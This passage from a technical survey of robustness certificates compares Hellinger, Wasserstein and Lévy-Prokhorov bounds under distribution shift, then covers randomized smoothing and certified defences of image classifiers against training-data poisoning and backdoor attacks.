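over all η above the largest class error. For the example this gives 5.8% again. To allow brand-new classes that the classifier always gets wrong, one requires η ≥ 1, and the bound rises to 7.0%. That is still a little over half of 12.9%.

This tighter certificate needs an error rate for every class, and rare classes have few test examples. With 1,000 classes and 50 test images in each, Hoeffding's margin is 34 percentage points per class if all the limits are to hold together with 99% probability. The general certificate avoids this problem because it uses only overall averages. It also stays valid if the developer is wrong about the shift, for instance if the images become blurrier while the class frequencies change. Weber and colleagues' slides list tighter certificates for specific shifts as future work.

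For covariate shift the gap can vanish. If the input fully determines the correct label, it also determines whether the classifier is wrong. The worst Q then changes only how common each input is, not the labelling rule, so it is itself a covariate shift, and 12.9% is the exact answer. There is a gap only if labels are partly random. Suppose the 5% error came entirely from label noise that is the same for every input. Reweighting the existing inputs would then not change the error. Only new inputs could raise it, and they can make up at most 1.99% of the data at ρ = 0.1, so the error could not exceed 6.9%.

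### A criticism from time-series forecasting

Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026) object in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* that the theorem holds only below a threshold distance and therefore suits only small shifts. They compared its bound with their own on an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, that predicts a building's electricity use for the next 24 hours from the previous 96. They used a year of hourly measurements from a building in California and shifted the data by adding disturbances to the readings. The Hellinger bound became unusable once the disturbance reached about 0.35 kW. Their own bound stayed finite over the whole range they tested and was also tighter below the threshold.

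They write that the Hellinger bound diverges to infinity beyond the threshold, but for a bounded loss it only reaches M. Their test uses squared error, which has no maximum, so the theorem applies only after someone chooses a cap. Raising the cap moves the threshold further out but also makes the bound larger.

The threshold also depends on the model and the data. A classifier with 5% error reaches it only at ρ = 0.88, which is a large shift. In sequences, however, small disturbances add up over the hours, as they do over the pixels of an image. If the 96 readings were independent and Gaussian, moving each by 0.1 standard deviations would give H = 0.34, and moving each by 0.3 would give H = 0.81. Real hourly readings are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

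Termehchi and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting a linear model to the LSTM's internal states and calculating the largest factor by which that model can amplify a disturbance. Their bound on the change in loss is proportional to this factor and to the size of the disturbance, with an allowance for changes in the true output. In their experiments, the actual loss never exceeded this bound. The guarantee depends on the linear model approximating the network well and on the loss changing at a limited rate. It also requires access to the internal states.

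The certificate needs only a sample of losses, although they also describe the Hellinger method as assuming a known data distribution. They needed the distribution, which they approximated with a mixture of Gaussians, to convert a disturbance in kilowatts into a Hellinger distance.

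## The Wasserstein distance and its guarantees

If whole-number inputs all shift by 0.01, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is only 0.01, but the Hellinger distance is 1, its maximum, so a Hellinger certificate gives no useful guarantee. A Wasserstein certificate covers small movements of the data, provided that the loss changes slowly when an input moves.

### Transport plans and the ground metric

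Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan states how much sand to carry from each place to each other place so that pile P takes the shape of Q. In terms of probability, it is a joint distribution of pairs (z, z′) in which z has distribution P and z′ has distribution Q. The ground metric d(z, z′) is the distance between two data points, and it gives

W1(P, Q) = the smallest average of d(z, z′) over all transport plans,

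W2(P, Q) = the square root of the smallest average of d(z, z′)² over all transport plans.

Neither formula contains densities, so P can be discrete and Q continuous.

For lengths spread evenly from 0 to 1 metre under P and from 0 to 2 metres under Q, one transport plan doubles every length, so a length x moves by x and the average distance is 0.5 metres. Another plan leaves half of the probability at each length in place and moves the other half up by 1 metre, which gives the same average. No plan has a smaller average, because the two means are 0.5 metres apart. W1 is therefore 0.5 metres, and its value changes with the unit of the ground metric. W2 uses the root mean square distance, which gives more weight to long moves. The doubling plan is optimal under W2 and gives 0.58 metres, while the other plan gives 0.71.

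For labelled data, the ground metric also needs a cost for changing a label. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, set this cost to infinity when only the inputs should move. Every label shift then lies infinitely far from P. If pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5% of patients, 4.9% of the probability mass must change label, and no certificate of finite radius covers this shift. With a finite cost κ per changed label, W1 would be at least 0.049κ, but the data do not determine κ.

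### Losses that change slowly

A loss has Lipschitz constant K if moving a data point by a distance d never changes the loss by more than K · d. For such a loss,

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + K · W1(P, Q).

If the loss ℓ has Lipschitz constant K, its mean under Q exceeds its mean under P by at most K · W1(P, Q). The proof uses the transport plan that pairs points z from P with points z′ from Q at the smallest average distance d(z, z′). Each pair satisfies ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z) ≤ K · d(z, z′), and averaging both sides over the plan gives the bound. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, W1(P, Q) is exactly the largest difference in means that any function with Lipschitz constant 1 can have between P and Q, so no smaller bound holds for every loss with Lipschitz constant K.

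The bound doesn't depend on the variance or maximum of the loss. If a forecaster's loss is the absolute error in degrees, the Lipschitz constant K is 1, so a shift in the distribution of true temperatures of at most 0.5 degrees in W1 distance raises the average loss by at most 0.5 degrees.

Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, prove that the worst case over the ball equals the mean loss plus K · ρ if the loss is convex in the data, as the absolute error is. For other losses, they bound the gap between the worst case and this formula by comparing the loss with its convex envelope, the highest convex function that never exceeds it. On an unbounded input space, the envelope of a loss with a maximum is constant. Their estimate then allows a gap as large as K · ρ itself, so it does not show how much the formula overstates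 the worst case.

The practical difficulty is computing K, because finding the Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on all cases. Developers can multiply upper bounds for the separate layers, but the product is often far above the true constant. Cranko and colleagues instead use kernel classifiers, which score an input by its similarity to stored examples and whose Lipschitz constant they can approximate efficiently. They generated 100 such classifiers with random weights from handwritten digits and compared the Lipschitz bound with the loss under an attack on each image. The two values were close for all 100 classifiers.

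### The worst case in a Wasserstein ball

The Lipschitz bound uses only the steepest slope of the loss. An exact formula uses the whole loss. Let c(z, z₀) be the cost of moving a data point from z₀ to z, and let ρ be the allowed average cost. The worst-case risk is then the smallest value, over all γ ≥ 0, of

γρ + E_P[φ_γ(z₀)], where φ_γ(z₀) = the maximum over z of ℓ(z) − γ · c(z, z₀).

The number γ sets the penalty for moving a point, and φ_γ(z₀) is the highest loss at any point z after subtracting the penalty γ · c(z, z₀). Every γ gives a valid bound, because ℓ(z) ≤ φ_γ(z₀) + γ · c(z, z₀) for every pair, and averaging this inequality over a transport plan with cost at most ρ gives the formula. Sinha and colleagues prove that the smallest of these bounds equals the worst-case expected loss when the loss and cost are continuous.

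Like the dual for the Hellinger ball, the Wasserstein dual replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number. However, computing φ_γ requires the loss at every input, while the Hellinger dual requires it only at the test examples.

A forecast scored by squared error illustrates the formula. The errors are Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation of one degree, so the average loss is 1. The transport cost is the squared distance, and ρ = w² for a W2 radius w. For γ > 1, the maximum is φ_γ(x) = γx²/(γ − 1), which averages γ/(γ − 1). The minimizing γ is 1 + 1/w, and the worst-case risk is (1 + w)². For a radius of 0.1 degrees, this risk is 1.21, and a Q that stretches every error by 10% attains it.

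Neither a Hellinger ball nor a W1 ball of positive radius gives a finite limit for squared error. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) explain the W1 case in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*. An opponent with a W1 budget of ε can move a share ε/R of the data by a distance R, which adds about εR to the average squared error, and R has no upper limit. W1 therefore suits losses that grow at most linearly with distance, and W2 suits losses that grow with its square.

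### Why error rates are difficult

The 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between correct and wrong answers, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. In an extreme example from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, P puts all its probability on 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 at every positive value. The true loss is 0, but the worst-case loss is 1 for every positive radius, because moving the probability an arbitrarily small distance above 0 is enough to raise the loss to 1. The bound therefore does not shrink to the true loss as the radius goes to zero.

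In less extreme cases, the worst-case error depends on where the classifier's errors lie. Suppose that image brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that a classifier is wrong only above 0.95, so its error is 5%. The shift that adds the most errors for a given W1 distance moves the images just below 0.95 up to that value. Moving all images between 0.95 − s and 0.95 gives a W1 distance of s²/2, so a W1 radius of 0.001 allows s = 0.045 and a worst-case error of 9.5%. A radius of 0.01 allows an error of 19.1%.

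Suppose another classifier is wrong on a thin stripe at the end of every thousandth of the scale. Its error is also 5%, but every image is close to an error, so a radius of 0.0003 is enough to raise the error to 100%. Both classifiers have the same Hellinger certificate, 12.9% at a radius of 0.1, because it depends only on the test error. Nobody can rule out such stripes in a black-box classifier, so its Wasserstein worst case is 100% at any radius.

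The difficulty disappears if the error region is known. When the region is a polytope, meaning it has flat sides, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn reduce the worst case around a sample to a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Their result requires a ground metric that sums the changes in all coordinates or takes the largest.

Certificates for single inputs can also bound error under a Wasserstein shift. Suppose a classifier is correct with a certified radius of r on 80% of the data. Under a shift with W1 at most w, at most a fraction w/r of the data can move farther than r, since otherwise the average movement would exceed w. If labels do not change, the new error is at most 20% + w/r, which is 25% for w = 0.05r. Randomized smoothing is a common way to get such radii for large networks.

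### A certificate for smooth networks

Sinha and colleagues certify losses other than the 0-1 loss by making the maximum in φ_γ easy to find. They require the loss to be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most S times the distance moved. Subtracting γ times the squared distance then gives a concave function if γ is large enough, so gradient ascent reaches its single peak. Their condition, γ ≥ S, works for every cost they allow, but γ ≥ S/2 is enough for the plain squared distance.

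The certificate is γρ plus the average of φ_γ over the data. Because γ cannot go below the limit, the bound grows at least in proportion to ρ when the radius is large, even if the true worst case grows more slowly. The paper therefore claims guarantees only for small to moderate amounts of robustness. The certificate equals the exact worst case around the sample at one radius, the average squared distance between the data points and their peaks.

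The smoothness requirement limits which networks can be used. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, and therefore have a corner at zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for such a network is NP-hard. They recommend ELU units, which have no corner.

Training replaces each example with its peak and then updates the network, which takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, all the networks compared reached at least 99% accuracy on unperturbed images. The network trained this way resisted small attacks as well as or better than the others, but it did worse against large ones. The chosen γ made the function concave for only 98% of the training images. For the rest, gradient ascent can stop below the true maximum, and the computed bound can then be too low.

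Their theorem also adds a margin for sampling error that holds for all settings of the network's weights at once. They warn that this margin may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications, and they leave it out of their plots of the certificate. A much smaller margin suffices for one fixed model and one fixed γ. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, so does φ_γ, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average. With 10,000 fresh test examples and 99% confidence, the margin is 1.5 percentage points, regardless of the number of pixels.

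### Balls around a sample

In that calculation, the ball is centred on the unknown P, as in the Hellinger certificate. The Wasserstein distance also allows a ball centred on the sample. A Hellinger ball of radius below 1 around a sample contains no continuous distribution, but a Wasserstein ball does, because spreading each example's share of probability over its immediate surroundings adds only a small Wasserstein distance.

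Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use this to treat the ball as a confidence set for P. If the probability of extreme values falls off fast enough, the chance that P lies farther than ε from a sample of n examples in d dimensions is at most

c₁ · exp(−c₂ n ε^max(d, 2)) for ε ≤ 1 and d ≠ 2,

where c₁ and c₂ depend on P's tails and on d. The radius needed for a fixed confidence therefore shrinks like n^(−1/d) in more than two dimensions. The reason is that n examples divide the space into n regions of probability 1/n each. In a cube with sides of length 1, such a region has sides of n^(−1/d), and probability has to travel about that far to fill it.

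| Dimensions | Scale of the radius for n = 10,000 | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4 times as much |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1,024 times as much |
| 3,072 (a small colour photograph) | 0.997 | 2^3,072 times as much |

For images, a ball that provably contains P is nearly as wide as the space. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that the formula also gives a larger radius than necessary, because its constants are too large and because the worst-case loss over the ball can bound the true loss even if P lies outside. They advise choosing the radius by resampling the data or testing on held-out data, which gives up the formal guarantee.

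The Wasserstein ball around the sample remains useful in optimization. Researchers had thought that Wasserstein balls made decision problems hard to solve, and the best existing methods could not guarantee finding the true optimum. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that, under mild conditions, finding the worst-case expected loss over the ball is a finite convex problem if the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions.

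### Shifts that the two distances rank in opposite order

In a simplified model of photographs with 3,072 pixel values, each value is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Two typical photographs then lie about √(2 × 3,072) σ ≈ 78σ apart. One possible shift moves 1% of the photographs by a distance D in the same direction, and another raises every pixel value of every photograph by 0.1σ.

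| Shift | H | W1 | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of photographs move by 78σ | 0.071 | 0.78σ | 7.6σ |
| 1% of photographs move by 1,000σ | 0.071 | 10σ | 100σ |
| Every pixel value rises by 0.1σ | 0.99 | 5.5σ | 5.5σ |

In the first two rows, H is the contamination value from before, and it does not depend on D once the moved photographs no longer overlap with the others. W1 is 0.01 · D. W2 is about a tenth of D because it is the square root of the average squared distance.

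In the last row, every photograph moves by 0.1σ × √3,072 ≈ 5.5σ, only 7% of the distance between two typical photographs. The affinity is still only exp(−3.84) ≈ 0.02, which puts H close to its maximum, because small changes add up over independent pixels.

The pixel change is much larger than both contaminations in Hellinger distance but smaller than both in W2. The order under W1 matches the Hellinger order when D is 78σ and differs from it when D is more than 554σ.

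Which certificate is useful depends on how each distance ranks the shifts. For the classifier with 5% error, the Hellinger certificate reaches 100% at a radius of 0.88, so it gives no protection against the pixel change. If a loss rises by at most 0.01 for each σ of movement, its Wasserstein certificate for the pixel change is the mean loss plus 0.055. For the contamination at 1,000σ, the same Lipschitz bound adds 0.10. It would add 1.0 if the outliers were ten times farther away, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The Hellinger certificate for 1% contamination stays at 10.2% however far away the outliers are.

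#### Inequalities between the distances

If the data space has a finite diameter, the largest distance between any two points, then

W1 ≤ diameter × TV.

Aolaritei and colleagues note that total variation (TV) is itself a transport cost, where moving a point any distance costs 1 and leaving it in place costs 0. The plan that minimizes this cost moves a fraction TV of the data, and each piece travels at most the diameter of the data space, so W1 ≤ TV × diameter. Since TV ≤ H√(2 − H²), every Hellinger ball lies inside a Wasserstein ball. At H = 0.1, W1 ≤ 0.141 × diameter. For 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, the diameter is 55, so W1 can be as large as 7.8, which is too large for most networks' Lipschitz bounds to give a useful certificate.

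In general, no such inequality holds in the other direction. In the whole-number example, W1 can be arbitrarily small while TV and H are both 1. A converse exists only if different data points are always at least some distance s > 0 apart. Any mass that moves then travels at least s, so TV ≤ W1/s.

### A direct comparison on Gaussian data

Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger certificate with those of Sinha and Cranko. To satisfy the assumptions of all three, they chose their artificial dataset of two Gaussian clouds in the plane, with σ = 1 and centres at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The shift moved every point by the same δ, so W2 equals ‖δ‖, which also determines H. They used the Jensen-Shannon loss, which is smooth, and small fully connected networks with ELU units, of varying width and depth.

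All three bounds approached the true average loss as δ went to zero. The Sinha certificate became vacuous quickly as δ grew, and both Wasserstein certificates loosened as the networks became larger. The Hellinger certificate barely changed with the architecture, since it uses only the mean and variance of the loss.

The smoothness constant S explains much of the loosening. Weber and colleagues compute it from how much each layer can stretch distances. By their formula, a network of three layers that do not stretch distances has S ≈ 1.4. If each layer can double distances, S is about 67, and with ten such layers it exceeds a million. For a movement of 0.1, the penalty term S‖δ‖² is 0.014 for the three layers that do not stretch distances and 0.67 for the three that can double them. Weber and colleagues also require γ ≥ S, although S/2 is enough for the squared distance they use, so the penalty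 term in the baseline can be twice as large as necessary.

For a small movement δ, the Hellinger-based Gram bound adds about ‖δ‖ · √V/σ, where √V is the standard deviation of the loss and σ that of the clouds. The Lipschitz bound adds K · ‖δ‖, so the Gram bound is smaller if √V/σ is below K. For a loss between 0 and 1, √V never exceeds 0.5, so with σ = 1 the Gram bound's slope is at most 0.5 for any network, while the computed K can grow without limit. For a given √V, making the clouds a hundred times narrower makes the Gram bound's slope a hundred times larger. In the limit where the clouds have no width, as with whole-number data, the Gram bound is useless for any nonzero δ.

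The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a black-box bound can beat Wasserstein bounds whose constants come from multiplying layer by layer, when the data are smooth at the scale of the movement. It does not test networks designed to have small Lipschitz constants, or real images, whose density is unknown and which may occupy only a thin part of pixel space. The ImageNet certificates have no Wasserstein baseline for comparison, because the baselines' assumptions fail there.

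### Sets that allow both movement and reweighting

Real shifts often combine a small change in every input with a few entirely new inputs. Aolaritei and colleagues cover both with Lévy-Prokhorov sets, which let every point move by up to ε and a share ρ of the probability mass be replaced arbitrarily. The corresponding distance is again a transport cost, in which a move counts as 1 if it is longer than ε and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0 the set is a total variation ball, and with ρ = 0 it contains the distributions reachable without moving any point farther than ε.

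In the photograph example, ε = 5.6σ and ρ = 1% cover the pixel change and both contaminations. A Hellinger ball would need a radius of 0.99 to contain all three, and a W2 ball would need 100σ. The classifier that is correct with a certified radius of r on 80% of the data has an error of at most 20% + ρ when ε = r, or 21% with 1% of the data replaced. Aolaritei and colleagues report that prediction sets built this way kept their coverage on MNIST, ImageNet and iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs with natural shifts between camera locations.

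One can also use a Hellinger ball instead of the replaced share. If every input first moves by up to r, the error of the same classifier is at most 20%. If the resulting distribution then shifts by a Hellinger distance of at most 0.1, the angle formula raises the limit to 32.4%. For other bounded losses, one can apply the Gram bound to φ_γ instead of ℓ and add γρ, because φ_γ has the same maximum M. This certificate covers reweighting, some new data and movement of the inputs, but unlike the plain Hellinger certificate, it requires knowledge of smoothness or Lipschitz properties.

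Outliers in the developer's own sample cause a related problem. If 1% of the records lie 1,000σ away because of faulty equipment, a W1 ball around the sample needs a radius of about 10σ to include the clean distribution. That ball also contains distributions in which every record has moved by 10σ. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025), which concerns models that many devices train together, uses an unbalanced Wasserstein distance instead. This lets the centre of the ball change to a nearby distribution at a penalty, so the optimization can give the outliers less weight instead of transporting them.

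Optimal-transport-regularized divergences follow the same idea. They add an f-divergence for reweighting P into an intermediate distribution to an optimal-transport term for moving that distribution to the target, and use the intermediate distribution that minimizes the sum. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (2026) addresses finite-sample guarantees for sets of distributions defined by these divergences.

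Sinkhorn distances add an entropy penalty to the transport plan, which discourages sending a data point to a single destination. The worst-case plan therefore spreads each point over its surroundings, and the maximum in φ_γ becomes a soft maximum, the logarithm of an average of exponentials. That average is defined for the 0-1 loss too, and sampling can estimate it without a search for the worst input. However, if the entropy is measured relative to volume, the set contains no Q that puts probability on individual points, so it excludes drift in whole-number inputs. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026) cites sampling methods for solving such problems.

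An ordinary Wasserstein ball has one transport budget for the whole space, so the worst-case distribution can use all of it where the loss is most sensitive. In *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Papagoudis and Boskos (2026) still model shift only as movement of probability mass, but they split the space into regions fixed in advance and limit the transport cost in each one. In their simulations, the resulting decisions could outperform those from ordinary Wasserstein balls.

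## Guarantees obtained by adding noise to inputs

A Wasserstein certificate requires a loss that changes slowly as the input moves, which developers can rarely prove for a large network. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by adding random noise to copies of each input and replacing the network's output with its average output on those copies. This average changes slowly for any network, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs have almost the same distribution.

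When the whole-number inputs drift by 0.01, H is 1 without noise. Suppose the developer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every input, old and new. The Hellinger distance between the two noisy distributions is then less than 0.004. If the network has a 5% error on the old noisy inputs, its error on the new noisy inputs is at most 5.2%.

### From a movement to a limit on the answer

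Let σ now be the standard deviation of the added noise, and let N(x) be the distribution of noisy copies of an input x. Suppose a network classifies 90% of these copies as "pedestrian", and someone replaces x with an input x′ at distance r. Four steps give a bound on how far the 90% can fall.

1. The noisy copies of x′ have the distribution N(x′), which is N(x) moved by r. The noise is equally strong in all directions, so only the direction from x to x′ matters, and the formula for a Gaussian whose mean moves gives H² = 1 − exp(−r²/8σ²). For r = 0.5σ, H is 0.175.
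2. The network turns each noisy copy into an answer. By the data-processing inequality, the two distributions of answers are at most 0.175 apart.
3. The answers form a coin that lands on "pedestrian" 90% of the time for x. The angle formula shows that a coin within 0.175 of it lands on "pedestrian" at least 70.8% of the time.
4. As long as the share stays above 50%, "pedestrian" remains the most frequent answer. The largest r for which the bound guarantees this is the certified radius.

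The argument is the same as for distribution shift, with N(x) in place of P and N(x′) in place of Q. But the developer chooses the noise and therefore knows the exact distance between N(x) and N(x′) for every r, whereas nobody has a formula for the distance between two populations of photographs.

### The exact radius for Gaussian noise

Lecuyer and colleagues (2019) derived the first of these guarantees from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one person's record can change the output of a computation. Li and colleagues then obtained larger certified radii with Rényi divergences. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the largest radius that can be proved solely from how often the classifier predicts the same class under noise.

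Of all the networks that would answer "pedestrian" on 90% of the noisy copies of x, the worst is the one that gives this answer on the fewest noisy copies of x′. It can be found with an argument similar to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to decide which of two distributions produced an observation. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes this network as the one that answers "pedestrian" where copies of x are likely and copies of x′ are unlikely.

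For Gaussian noise, the density of N(x′) relative to N(x) rises steadily in the direction from x to x′. The worst network therefore answers "pedestrian" up to a flat boundary at right angles to that direction, and something else beyond it. For the share to be 90%, the boundary must be at a distance of 1.28σ from x, which is σΦ⁻¹(0.9), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Moving the input by r towards the boundary leaves a share of

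Φ(1.28 − r/σ).

At r = 0.5σ this is 78.3%, compared with 70.8% from the Hellinger bound. It falls to 50% at r = 1.28σ, which is the certified radius. If the developer also knows that no other answer has a probability above 5%, the radius rises to σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.05)) = 1.46σ.

No method can prove a larger radius without more information, because a network could match everything the developer has observed and still change its answer just beyond 1.28σ. A particular network may be stable over a much larger distance.

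#### Estimating the share

Nobody can calculate the 90% exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most frequent answer, then 100,000 new copies to find a lower limit on its share with 99.9% confidence. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit is 99.993%, so this procedure cannot certify a radius larger than about 3.8σ.

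Prediction alone is faster. With 100 noisy copies of each photograph, it took 0.15 seconds per photograph, but the method declined to answer on 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined on 1%.

They also had to train the network on noisy images, because natural photographs and heavily noisy ones hardly overlap. A network trained only on clean photographs would meet unfamiliar inputs every time. More noise gives larger radii but less accuracy, as Cohen and colleagues found on ImageNet:

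| Certified radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best noise level σ for this radius | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Correct without any attack | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Correct and certified at this radius | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |

A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by its full range of 255, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 each.

### Four radii for the same network

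Any divergence that obeys the data-processing inequality gives a certified radius by the same four steps. *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) derives the radius for several such divergences. If a network has two possible answers and gives one of them on 90% of noisy inputs, the certificate fails when the bound on the divergence allows that share to fall to 50%.

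- **Total variation.** The two coins are 0.4 apart. The distance between N(x) and N(x′) is 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1, which reaches 0.4 at r = 1.05σ.
- **KL divergence.** The divergence of the fair coin from the original is 0.511. For the noise it is r²/2σ², which reaches 0.511 at r = 1.01σ.
- **Hellinger distance.** The affinity of the coins is √0.45 + √0.05 = 0.894. For the noise it is exp(−r²/8σ²), which falls to 0.894 at r = 0.94σ.

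The exact radius is 1.28σ. The order of the other three depends on the share, as the radii in units of σ show:

| Share of the top answer | Exact | Total variation | KL | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.32 | 1.80 | 1.43 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 1.35 | 2.35 | 1.59 |

Total variation gives a nearly exact radius when the vote is close. But even if the network gives the same answer on every noisy copy, the certified radius is at most 1.35σ with total variation and 1.67σ with the Hellinger distance. Both radii are limited because the two distances between a fair coin and one that always lands the same way are well below 1, their maximum value. The KL divergence of the fair coin from the other is infinite, so the KL radius grows without limit as the vote approaches unanimity.

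Hayes ranks the Hellinger radius above the KL radius for every share below 99.8%. That ranking comes from a formula that gives the KL divergence between the two noise distributions as r²/σ², twice its true value. The error makes the KL radius 0.71σ at a 90% share. With the correct value, the KL radius is never below the Hellinger radius when there are two answers. It also equals the chi-squared radius, although Hayes ranks the chi-squared radius strictly higher.

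On the same scale, the older formula of Lecuyer and colleagues, as Hayes gives it, certifies a radius of 0.39σ at 90%. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) restates another older formula, from Li and colleagues, which uses the Rényi order above 1 that gives the largest radius. At 90%, that order is about 1.5 and the radius is 1.03σ.

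### What a single divergence leaves out

A Hellinger ball around N(x) contains every distribution within a given distance, but few of them are shifted versions of N(x). To lower the share of correctly answered copies from 90% to 50%, the worst distribution in the ball makes the wrongly answered 10% of copies five times as common. Shifting N(x) by 0.94σ makes only 1.5% of copies at least five times as common. The Hellinger certificate stops at 0.94σ because of a distribution that no shift of that size can produce.

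When the input moves by 1.05σ, the probability of the event that determines the total variation rises from 30% to 70%, so the total variation certificate has to allow for a gain of 40 percentage points. The network's wrong answers cover only 10% of the noisy copies, though, and a region of that size can gain at most 31 points from this movement.

The hockey-stick divergence can measure the relevant region directly. For two Gaussians, the event B that maximises Q(B) − γP(B) is everything beyond a flat boundary whose position depends on γ. When the input moves by 1.28σ, setting γ = 2.27 places this boundary exactly on the worst network's decision boundary, so this one divergence certifies 1.28σ. At γ = 1, which gives total variation, the boundary lies halfway between x and x′. The value of γ does not have to be precise, since γ = 2 certifies 1.275σ.

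### Certificates for any noise

The exact argument requires knowing which noisy copies become more common when the input is moved, and by how much. This is easy for Gaussian noise but can be very hard for other kinds. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) replaces this problem with one that a computer can solve for any noise whose divergences can be bounded.

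The method starts with the set of noise distributions N(x′) for all the inputs x′ that an attacker may choose. This set has a complicated shape, so the method encloses it in a larger one. For one or more f-divergences, it finds the largest value that any allowed change to the input can cause, then includes every distribution within all of these limits. The larger set is convex, so its worst case is easy to find. Any guarantee for the larger set also holds for the smaller one.

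What remains depends on how much the developer knows about the network. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, restate the two main cases:

- If the developer knows only a lower limit on the share of the top answer and an upper limit on that of the runner-up, the search covers just three probabilities: the top answer, the runner-up and everything else. The certificate holds if the top answer stays at least level with the runner-up for all probabilities within the divergence limits. With two answers, this is the coin calculation above.
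- If the developer knows how the network's scores vary over the noisy copies, a dual problem uses all of this information. Like the dual for a Hellinger ball, it needs a search over only a few numbers, one for each divergence and one more.

Dvijotham and colleagues also proved that hockey-stick divergences at two well-chosen values of γ, one for the top answer and one for the runner-up, always recover the exact answer in the first case, so no other divergence can improve the certificate there. Other divergences remain in use because hockey-stick values are hard to compute for complicated noise. *CRFL* (2021) extends the framework to noise added to the parameters of a model that many devices train together, and uses a formula based on the KL divergence to protect the model against attackers among the devices.

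#### Many small changes

The certified radius does not depend on the number of pixels, but it limits the total distance, so small changes to many values add up. In a photograph with 3,072 values, a radius of 1.28σ allows every value to change at once by only 0.023σ. In an ImageNet photograph, which has about 150,000 values, the same radius allows only 0.0033σ.

Hayes tried other noise distributions, but the certified change per pixel still shrinks as the number of pixels grows. Zheng and colleagues proved a lower limit on the noise that any method of this kind needs under their Rényi-based definition of robustness. For inputs with d values, Gaussian noise exceeds that limit by a factor of only about √(ln d), so other distributions can improve on it only slightly. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise, so the developer can partly compensate by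 raising σ.

### Training data that an attacker has altered

Rose and Oprea apply the method to the whole training process. In a poisoning attack, someone alters part of the training data so that the trained model makes mistakes. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also adds a trigger to the test input. Rose and Oprea treat the training set and the test input as one large input and randomize all of it. They draw a random subset of the training examples, add noise to the images, replace some labels at random, add noise to the test input and train a model. They repeat this thousands of times and take a vote among the models' predictions.

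The attacker is limited in how many training examples it can alter, how far it can change each image, whether it can change labels, and how far it can change the test input. The exact test is impractical here because the noise distribution is a mixture of 10⁴⁰⁰ parts, one for each possible ordered random draw of 100 from 10,000 training examples.

They solve this by comparing the original and altered data draw by draw. Both sides use the same draws with the same probabilities, so the divergence between the two mixtures is at most the average divergence between matching parts. The divergence for one draw depends only on how many altered examples it contains, so an average over 10⁴⁰⁰ draws becomes a sum of 101 terms.

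Suppose the attacker alters 100 of the 10,000 examples, each by a distance of σ. The table uses their formula for total variation. A vote with a 90% majority is safe if the result is below 0.4.

| Defence | Total variation | Majority safe |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only, all examples used | above 0.999999 | no |
| Random draws of 100, no noise | 0.63 | no |
| Random draws of 100, with noise | 0.29 | yes |

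Noise alone fails because the changes to 100 images add up to a distance of 10σ. Random draws without noise also fail, because 63% of the draws contain at least one altered example, and a single one could change the model completely. With both, most draws contain at most one altered example, and the noise masks much of its effect.

In their certificates, Rose and Oprea use hockey-stick divergences wherever they can compute them, because these don't loosen the certificate. Otherwise they use Rényi divergences, which add up over independent parts. For example, if the attacker changes both an image and its label, the Rényi divergence for the pair is the sum of the two. They see no separate use for the squared Hellinger distance, since it contains the same information as the Rényi divergence of order ½.

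The experiments used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with 10,000 models per certificate for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. One test used only the digits 1 and 7, under a backdoor attack. With 2% of the training data altered, the method certified more than 45% of the test images. An earlier method that adds noise but does not draw subsets certified none once more than 0.5% of the training data was altered.

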